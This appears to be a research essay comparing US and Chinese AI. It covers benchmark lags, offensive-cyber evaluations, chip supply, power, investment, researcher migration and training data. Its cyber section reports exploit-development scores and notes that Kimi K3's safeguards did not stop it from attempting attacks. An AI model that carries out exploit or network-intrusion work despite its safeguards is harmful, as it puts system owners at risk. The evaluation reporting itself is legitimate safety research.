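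| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | Not given here | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | Not given here | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was the best open-weight model the two institutes had tested for cyber ability, but it was far behind the leading American models. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

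The institutes called these results preliminary, and they based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so K3 was compared with what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. These limitations don't come close to explaining a result of 0 against 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as one possible reason K3 did so much better on general tests than on this one.

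By AISI's December tests, K3's successor had matched the level American models had reached on cyber ranges in June. In May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). In September Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to do so. That suggests Amodei's range was slightly high. GLM-5.3 could do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less well, scoring 160 on Epoch's cyber index against 165.

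### How the gap has moved since 2023

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's general index since 2023 has been American. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The record for open-weight models goes back about as far. SemiAnalysis starts it with Meta's Llama 2, which was released in 2023 and approached the level of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table below combines Raschka's figures with those from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which also uses Artificial Analysis scores but a different index. Each lag is measured up to the model's release date.

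| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Release | Lag in months | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | July 2024 | 2.3 | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | December 2024 | 9.8 | yaroslavvb |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.3 | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | April 2026 | 2.2 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | China | June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 3.1 | Raschka |
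| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 2.1 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | US | December 2026 | 5.7 | Raschka |

DeepSeek released V3 and R1 a month apart, and the lag more than halved between them, so a trend line drawn in either month would have been badly wrong. Some of that drop may come from the change of index, but R1 was also DeepSeek's first strong reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering.

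Other series from 2025 and 2026 move in different directions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. The average lag for open-weight models on Epoch's general index rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence analysts that the performance gap fell to 6 per cent in June, from 10–15 per cent over the previous year.

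Artificial Analysis's main index shows the gap shrinking and then growing. In April 2026 the best open-weight models were six points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and in July K3 was three points behind. The gap was 18 points in December, but that figure comes from a new version of the index with harder questions, so the jump from three to 18 means little. However, Huxiu also reports that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, while the best Chinese score rose by only one point. This is evidence that the gap widened in the autumn, but it covers a very short period, and one strong Chinese release could reverse the change.

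Together, these figures fit a lead that has varied between roughly two and ten months since 2024. The near-disappearance that Abiri's figures suggested in early 2025 hasn't happened, nor has the steady widening that CNAS expected from the American advantage in compute.

### Where the errors come from

Like MMLU, some newer tests have become too easy to separate the best models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists results for six models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All six score between 91 and 94.1 per cent, with GLM-5.2 slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Scores are further apart on CritPt, a test of research-level physics that no model has come close to completing. K3 scores 23.4, Claude Fable 5 scores 28.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3. Tests that are too easy can also hide differences between American models. Epoch AI found that early tests made Mythos Preview look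 about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber work because both scored close to the maximum, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

Developers can also train towards the tests, on purpose or by accident, since published questions end up online. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares open and closed models on eight benchmarks with private questions and nine with public ones. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the private tests but only four to six months behind on the public ones. The comparison uses only about 110 data points, and the private tests may be harder in other ways, but a difference of four months is as large as many estimates of the whole gap. This difference may also help explain why Chinese models fell so far on the new version of Artificial Analysis's index, which gives unpublished questions 60 per cent of the weight.

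Leaderboards based on votes are also limited by what voters can judge. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, which mostly means building web pages. Voters can judge whether a page looks good and works, but they are much less able to judge whether a long proof is correct or a program is secure. Those kinds of work matter most to the argument about a lasting lead.

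A model's score also depends on how much computing it may use during the test. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) than similar tests of Fable or Sol use. This can matter a great deal. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures cyber ability by the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. When the testers reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, this length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Recent models have doubled it every 5.7 months, so the bigger budget was worth

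log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of progress. Part of the gain may simply come from giving the model a second try. Even half of it would be larger than most estimates of the American lead.

AISI gives every model the same number of tokens, but those tokens cost more with some models than with others. AISI calculates that, at list prices, one attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

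The hardest error to correct is that both countries have models outsiders can't test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If each side waits a while before releasing what it has, then

real lead = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

As a hypothetical example, suppose Chinese laboratories release models three months after American laboratories release comparable ones. If American laboratories hold their models back for three months before release and Chinese laboratories for one, the real American lead is five months. If the American delay is one month and the Chinese delay is three, the lead is one month.

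American companies do delay the public release of some models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had anything similar, and Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon two weeks before the public. Companies announced these delays, but a model can also spend months inside a laboratory before anyone outside hears of it. The length of Chinese delays is just as uncertain. Comparisons limited to open-weight models make these delays look shorter than they are, because they leave out models that Chinese companies offer only as a paid service or use only for their own research. Public tests may become least informative when the lead matters most, because a company that wanted to use its best model to develop the next one would have good reason to keep it private.

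### What a gap in months leaves out

Leading models now improve much more in a month than they used to. Epoch AI found that the top score on its general index rose by six points a year before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a four-month lag equalled two points. In the first months of 2026, a four-month lag equalled eight. The pace stayed high afterwards, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-5.2 scored about 152 in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, an average gain of about two points a month.

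Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides figures for the same calculation using the length of tasks that models can complete. It estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, while the task length of the best closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

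How much that difference matters depends on the task. In July 2026, K3 was useless for taking over a computer through the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench, while the best American models succeeded about half the time. But Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models are already good enough for many routine office tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. The lag between models also doesn't measure any lead in compute or adoption.

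## Counting compute, energy and capital

American and Chinese models are a few months apart, but the United States has somewhere between five and nine times as much compute. Chips are harder to copy than models or methods, so compute looks like the most secure part of the American lead. How secure it is depends on who controls the supply chain, how many chips each side really has, and whether the supply of electricity and money keeps up with demand.

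### From a chip design to a working data centre

An AI chip pairs a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data quickly. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits. A factory called a foundry prints them onto silicon wafers by lithography, which uses projected patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Packaging then joins the logic and memory on a shared base. Other firms build the finished chips into servers, and a data centre supplies power, cooling and fast connections.

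| Step | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (US) | Huawei, then Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | No working alternative likely before 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with almost 90% of leading-edge capacity | SMIC, at about half TSMC's transistor density |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, only now starting volume production |
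| Packaging | TSMC | Domestic firms, which must master bigger packages to meet Huawei's plans |
| Electricity | American utilities and private generators | A grid that supplies about twice as much power as America's |

SMIC has only older lithography machines, so it has to expose the same layer several times, which is slow and expensive. Epoch AI expects TSMC's twofold advantage in density to last until at least 2030.

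A shortage at any step limits the whole chain, since a logic die is useless without memory. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, found that fabrication, memory and packaging were all sold out for at least the first half of 2026. Demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers was three times what the company could make.

The American lead in compute therefore depends partly on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Feith (2026) complained to the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* that Dutch and Japanese firms still sell China tools and servicing that American rules are meant to deny it. China has a chokepoint of its own. According to ARI's *The Weakest Link*, China processed 99 per cent of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023, and data-centre cooling and computing hardware both depend on them.

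### One stock of chips, several uses

Training, experiments and customer services all use the same chips, so a company short of chips has to give fewer to its researchers or its customers. IFP expects running finished models to account for up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026.

A compute lead could matter even if two countries' models were equally good. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) suggests thinking of AI systems as "virtual employees". With ten times the compute, a country can employ about ten times as many.

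Parrack extends the argument with an example in which China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If each country spends 0.5 units on research, China has 0.5 left for everything else and the United States has 8.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. But American laboratories don't share their research. If four of them each spent 0.5 units on it, the United States would have 7 left, and the ratio would be 14 to 1. That is still an enormous advantage, provided there is useful work for all those AI workers to do.

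### How many chips each side has

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, first shipped in 2022. This measure works fairly well for training but less well for running trained models, which often depends more on how fast memory can deliver data. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slow arithmetic and fast memory. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 may beat an H100 at serving users.

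The lowest of the well-known ratios comes from *Why America Wins* by AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI's future. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate based on customs records and domestic production.

| Source | What it compares | US compute for each unit in China |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Advanced chips in 2024: 75% American, 15% Chinese | 5 |
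| Epoch AI | Where AI compute has ended up since 2022: 72% in the US, about 10% in China | 7 |
| Parrack | Total AI compute in 2026 | 9 |
| RAND | Total compute capacity in 2025 | 10 |
| Study cited by Anthropic | Future access to compute if Washington tightens its controls | 11 |

The 11 to 1 figure doesn't belong in an argument about the present, because it depends on a policy the United States had not adopted when Anthropic cited the figure. The other figures differ mostly because they are based on different definitions of what counts as Chinese.

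ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total consists of about 460,000 that China bought legally from foreign firms, 452,000 that smugglers brought in, 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers and just over a million that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of Chinese models also arrived at roughly 2.8 million, but some of that agreement must be luck because the ranges are so wide.

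ChinaTalk puts the world total at 20 million H100-equivalents, and IFP places about three-quarters of the world's AI compute in the United States, which would be 15 million. The ratio of that to the 1.8 million physically in China is about 8 to 1, or about 5 to 1 if the rented chips are included. Both ways of counting are reasonable, and the choice between them explains nearly all the difference between the AI Futures Project's figure and Parrack's.

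#### Rented and smuggled chips

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that distance shouldn't matter much for training and that rules on exporting Chinese users' data were probably a bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right about distance, since Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia. The bigger weakness of rented chips is that a foreign government can cut them off. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Washington and the American laboratories moved in November 2026 to block China's access to rented and smuggled chips and its distillation of American models.

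Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates. The first, on the export side, starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Epoch scales this figure up, assuming that outsiders detect perhaps a quarter of what goes missing, and scales it down for false allegations and failed deliveries. The second, on the Chinese side, multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the volume each one handles. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

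Epoch's detection rate is a guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but trade records confirm that the traffic is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Using Epoch's lowest figure in ChinaTalk's total would barely change the ratio, but using the highest would raise China's total to about 4 million and cut the American advantage to less than 4 to 1. So if people are badly wrong about the size of the US lead, they are more likely to have overestimated it than underestimated it.

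#### The biggest sites and the biggest projects

A national total may overstate or understate what one developer can use for a single large training run. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and worked out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

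The estimate for Horinger is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the world's largest, with a range of roughly 3 to 12 per cent. Horinger isn't a weak example, since only two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed it. But it holds only about 3 per cent of ChinaTalk's total, so this comparison can't be used to estimate the national ratio.

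China could narrow the gap between leading projects by pooling its chips. The AI Futures Project imagines Beijing putting two-thirds of the country's compute, or 10 per cent of the world's, into one national effort. If the top American company had 15 to 20 per cent, it would have at most twice as much compute as the Chinese project, even if America as a whole had five times as much as China. However, Beijing has made no concerted move to pool its compute, as Transformer reported.

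### What China can make for itself

If foreign chips became unavailable, China would depend mainly on Huawei. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, and are deliberately generous to Huawei. He doubled the high end of public estimates of its production, to 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. His central case was less than 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

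The outcome for 2026 looks closer to the generous case. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia this year. In the longer version of their research, from Epoch AI, they estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the totals in H100-equivalents are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's compute.

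But Huawei reached that level partly by using up foreign memory. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips contain Chinese HBM. Half use a slower kind of memory that suits only some tasks.

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Epoch thinks its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. The reason for the shortfall would change over that time:

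2026: 73 times less usable HBM × 2.7 times less compute per gigabyte ≈ 200 times less compute

2028: 11 times less usable HBM × 9 times less compute per gigabyte ≈ 100 times less compute

So China can solve much of its memory problem and still be far behind, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. The 1 per cent figure leaves out chips with slower memory, which at this year's volume would add less than half a percentage point in 2028. Even an optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production would let Huawei make only 12 to 18 per cent as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia makes in 2028.

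Huawei partly compensates by connecting far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, with up to 8,192 in a design due at the end of 2026. Its domestic output in 2028 would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's if measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. But peak speeds probably overstate what Huawei's chips can do in practice, because its software is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers.

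Huawei can't yet meet China's demand for its AI chips either, and has put off selling them abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). That makes Anthropic's scenario of cheap Huawei data centres spreading through poorer countries less likely for now.

A 25-fold gap in production is consistent with a national ratio of 5 or 9 to 1 because Nvidia sells to the whole world, other Chinese firms make chips too, and much of what China uses is foreign. If China lost its foreign supply, the ratio would move roughly towards the production gap. IFP estimates that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China would. With unlimited sales of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, the advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. For at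 least the next few years, China's share of the world's chips will depend more on US export policy than on Huawei's production.

### When power becomes the tighter limit

China consumes about twice as much electricity as the United States. ARI argues that China's central planning would also let it supply new data centres faster. So far, China's larger electricity supply has not made up for its shortage of chips. American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, and China's used about 140.

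A rough calculation shows why the two countries face different limits. Horinger runs about 113,000 chips on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and Cottier and Bye's chip count, so each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would use about 20 terawatt-hours a year, a seventh of what Chinese data centres used in 2024.

If each Nvidia chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, and three-quarters of the 5.9 million go to the United States, the chips there would use about 78 TWh a year. That is at least a third of what all American data centres used in 2024, and it excludes cooling and the chips that Google and Amazon design. The American load is about eight times as heavy relative to the size of the grid.

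Cheap power helps China use worse chips. On the same figures, Huawei's chips need about four times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing power. China can pay for the extra electricity more easily than America could, but it still has to make the chips.

For the United States, the timing depends on whether efficiency keeps up with demand. The new Nvidia chips in this example need about 9 gigawatts. If the compute America adds each year grew 2.5-fold annually and chips became 1.5 times as efficient a year, the power needed for each year's new chips would grow by two-thirds annually. It would reach about 70 gigawatts in 2030, nearly a tenth of the American grid's record peak load. If efficiency doubled every year instead, that year's new chips would need only 22 gigawatts. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation,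 so the lower figure is conceivable.

Power is therefore likely to become the tighter limit for America towards the end of this decade or soon after, while China remains short of chips. The AI Futures Project takes a similar view. It treats energy as a minor obstacle in 2027 and 2028 but expects China to be in a strong position if the decisive period comes in the 2030s. A chip advantage is worth less to a country that lacks the power to run the chips. American companies could build data centres in countries with spare power, but their compute would then also depend on foreign governments.

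### Who is paying

By late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes data centres, equipment and energy, but also leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it isn't comparable with a single year's investment. The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they no longer generate enough cash to cover their investment.

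Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion in 2026 alone. That averages about $160 billion each, roughly nine times what Alibaba plans to invest per year. In late 2025, McGuire put the overall ratio of American to Chinese cloud companies' spending at seven to one.

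Money is only partly an independent cause of the gap. According to McGuire, Chinese spending is low mainly because companies can't buy enough chips to fill more data centres. Extra money would partly go on higher prices, since smuggled chips can cost up to twice the normal rate. The Chinese state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, by Anthropic's account, but this hasn't bought the lithography machines it lacks.

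Revenue is a more basic weakness for China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. American developers can therefore justify far more investment, as long as investors believe their revenue will keep growing.

If that belief failed, the lead in compute would probably last longer than the lead in models, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, and all of them have other businesses. Most frontier developers rent at least some of their chips, so they are more exposed. With less money for training and experiments, American developers would advance the frontier more slowly, and a follower a few months behind could narrow the gap more easily. In the one-line model, *a* would fall and the lead would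 settle at a lower level.

A slump could also weaken the compute lead indirectly. Factories that are now sold out would have spare capacity, and Nvidia would badly want new customers, most obviously in China. Pressure to relax the export controls would then grow while the United States was adding fewer chips of its own.

### How quickly a lead in chips decays

Old chips remain useful for longer than the pace of new releases suggests. IFP reports that the rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, even though Nvidia had released a faster generation. Google said its eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use. Yet sales of new H100s and H200s outside China fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Once a company owns a chip, running it costs little more than the power and space it takes up.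 If power runs short, older chips will become harder to justify.

A compute lead erodes mostly because the total grows. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. If the world's stock grew at the same rate, today's chips would make up 40 per cent of it in a year, 16 per cent in two years and 6 per cent in three. A country therefore has to keep buying chips to stay ahead. If the United States stopped buying chips and China's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, a 9 to 1 US lead would disappear in about 2.4 years (ln 9 / ln 2.5).

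China can't grow that fast on its own chips. The earlier totals were 15 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 2.8 million for China. If the United States added none and Huawei added 1 million a year, which is Epoch's projection for 2028 with only Chinese HBM, China would need about 12 years to catch up. If it could also import 3 million H200s a year, the quantity McGuire considers for 2026, it would need about three. This counts each H200 as one H100-equivalent, since the two chips have roughly the same arithmetic speed. The gap has grown since ChinaTalk made its count, which would lengthen both periods.

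The 12-year figure depends on China making no breakthrough in manufacturing. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic to fit in more transistors without EUV, but the first AI chip to use the technique isn't due until 2030. A working Chinese EUV machine would matter more. The AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, and not until the late 2030s if it becomes strict. The lead in compute looks fairly safe for several years but not for several decades.

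### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC makes nearly all leading American AI chips, so a blockade of Taiwan or a war there could stop most of the growth in American compute at once. The company's factory in Arizona would replace only part of the loss.

A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would do damage far beyond AI. Bloomberg Economics estimates that it would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of global output (reported in Insurance Journal, 2026). China would suffer too, and Epoch AI calculates that its economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as America's.

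China wouldn't immediately take the lead in compute if Taiwan's output were lost. American companies would keep the chips they had, and China would lose most of its foreign supply as well. SMIC could keep producing, though it would need foreign parts and servicing for many of its machines. If it made about a million H100-equivalents a year, China would close the compute gap at the slow rate calculated above. The gap between Chinese and American models could close much sooner, since American developers would have to improve theirs with a fixed stock of chips.

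This gives China a way to stop the American advantage from growing, though using it would also hurt China. If Beijing came to believe that the advantage would soon be decisive, it might accept that harm, for the same reason that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and industry representatives played out a Chinese attempt to take control of Taiwan. They found that the United States generally had no good short-term response to losing Taiwan's chips.

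## Counting talent, data and know-how

People, data and ideas cross borders much more easily than chips, which have to pass through a port. If China could make up for its shortage of compute with more researchers, richer data or better methods, the American advantage in chips would matter less than the ratios suggest. Talent, data and know-how are also harder to count than chips, and most available figures measure proxies such as conference papers or internet users.

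### Where the researchers work

Studies of elite AI talent mostly count researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning. The newest is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Carnegie traced the careers of more than 10,000 of them, treating the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. The 2019 figures below come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), which used an older sample of 675 authors.

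| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Authors who work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

In six years China went from employing about a fifth as many of these researchers as the United States to employing 20 per cent more. Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2022 shares at 42 per cent for the United States and 28 per cent for China, which doesn't change the trend.

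Nearly all the researchers working in China started there, while about two-thirds of those working in the United States are immigrants. Chinese-origin authors who stayed in China make up about 39 per cent of the 2025 sample (0.57 × 0.69), and 41 per cent of the sample works in China. The United States keeps 89 per cent of its own researchers, but Americans are only 13 per cent of the sample. Those who stay are therefore about 12 per cent of the sample (0.13 × 0.89), or about a third of the 34 per cent who work in the United States.

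There are 30 Chinese-origin authors in the United States for every American-origin author in China, down from 46 in 2022. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) says the American-origin author "made the opposite journey", which is easily misread as referring to Chinese researchers who went home. Carnegie also reports a US net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025. That number matches the authors who work in the United States minus those who took their first degree there, so it reflects decades of migration rather than a single year's.

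NeurIPS has more than 25,000 authors, so Carnegie's comparison of them to Navy Seals overstates how selective the group is. In a separate count by *The Economist*, nearly half of China's researchers are still in education, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Counting authors also misses people who don't publish, and the leading American companies keep much of their best work secret. Google was the top institution in 2022 and Peking University in 2025. Chinese universities certainly improved, but Google may also have published less. The counts are good evidence that China trains many capable researchers, but much weaker evidence about whose researchers are best at building frontier models.

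### Who stays and who goes home

Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked in America. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The 87 stayed through long visa delays and a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

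There were only ten departures in six years, but a head count gives each person the same weight. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, April 2025) reported that only 24 per cent of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers had American ties, and that nearly 70 per cent of that group now worked in China. Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 authors across seven papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them also returned to China.

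This doesn't contradict Sheehan and Zhuang, because the samples are drawn from different groups. A list of people who write papers for a Chinese company will include many who live in China and very few who went to America and stayed. So 70 per cent isn't a return rate, and the figure of ten in 100 is a much better guide to how many leave.

The DeepSeek study shows that a company can get close to the frontier with staff who mostly never left China. Foreign experience still seems to help, since only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers have purely Chinese careers. The 80 authors with any American affiliation average 4,108 citations each, though a few famous papers can raise that average.

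### Visas on both sides

America is better at keeping Chinese researchers than at attracting new ones. Carnegie suggests this is because China's AI industry now offers good jobs and American visas have become harder to get. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that about 70 per cent of the AI researchers around them stayed in the United States. KrASIA also described Chinese companies recruiting from booths at NeurIPS.

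In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. Twenty states challenged the fee, and a federal judge struck it down in June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). In July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). President Trump nevertheless extended the fee to September 2027, and his administration has proposed a permanent version at $103,265 (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*). Employers can't be sure what they will owe while the appeal continues.

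A frontier laboratory can easily afford the $100,000 fee. ARI mentions alleged bonuses of up to $100 million for the most sought-after researchers. The fee would hurt start-ups more, and it generally doesn't apply to foreign students already in the country. In July, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) reported a new four-year limit on student visas. That limit could do more damage than the fee, because American doctorates often take longer than four years and around 90 per cent of the Chinese researchers who came for one have historically stayed long term.

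Since October 2025, China has offered a K visa to attract young foreign science and technology professionals with at least a bachelor's degree, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *K visa launched to attract STEM talent* (2025). Holders can work or start a business without an employer's sponsorship, though the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China Launches New Visa Program to Attract Foreign Talent* found many of the requirements unclear. The Straits Times reports that China still struggles to recruit despite the visa and generous grants. The NeurIPS figures don't show whether the visa works, because researchers wrote the 2025 papers before it existed.

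China may not need much foreign talent. ARI cites a projection that China would produce 77,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2025, compared with roughly 40,000 in America. China also had seven million software engineers in 2023, while America had four million. But America had more than twice as many per person, which is closer to what Ding considers important for spreading a technology through an economy.

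### Six kinds of data

Different stages of training need different data, so Xi's remark that China has plenty of data is true but not very informative. ARI describes three stages. Pretraining gives a model general knowledge and takes trillions of tokens of raw text. Fine-tuning teaches it to follow instructions and takes millions of curated examples. Reinforcement learning improves its reasoning by having it attempt millions of tasks with known solutions, or practise in simulated environments.

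| Kind of data | Main use | Can one country keep it to itself? | Main legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | General knowledge | Mostly no, though many Chinese sites block foreign visitors | Copyright, and privacy law for personal details |
| Licensed books, news and archives | Reliable and specialist knowledge | Rarely, since owners can sell to several buyers | Copyright and the terms of the licence |
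| User interactions | Finding out what users want and where models fail | Yes, if companies keep the logs private and the state limits exports | Privacy law and rules on moving data abroad |
| Expert-written tasks | Reasoning, coding and professional work | Only for a while, since experts can write similar tasks for others | Contracts and trade secrets |
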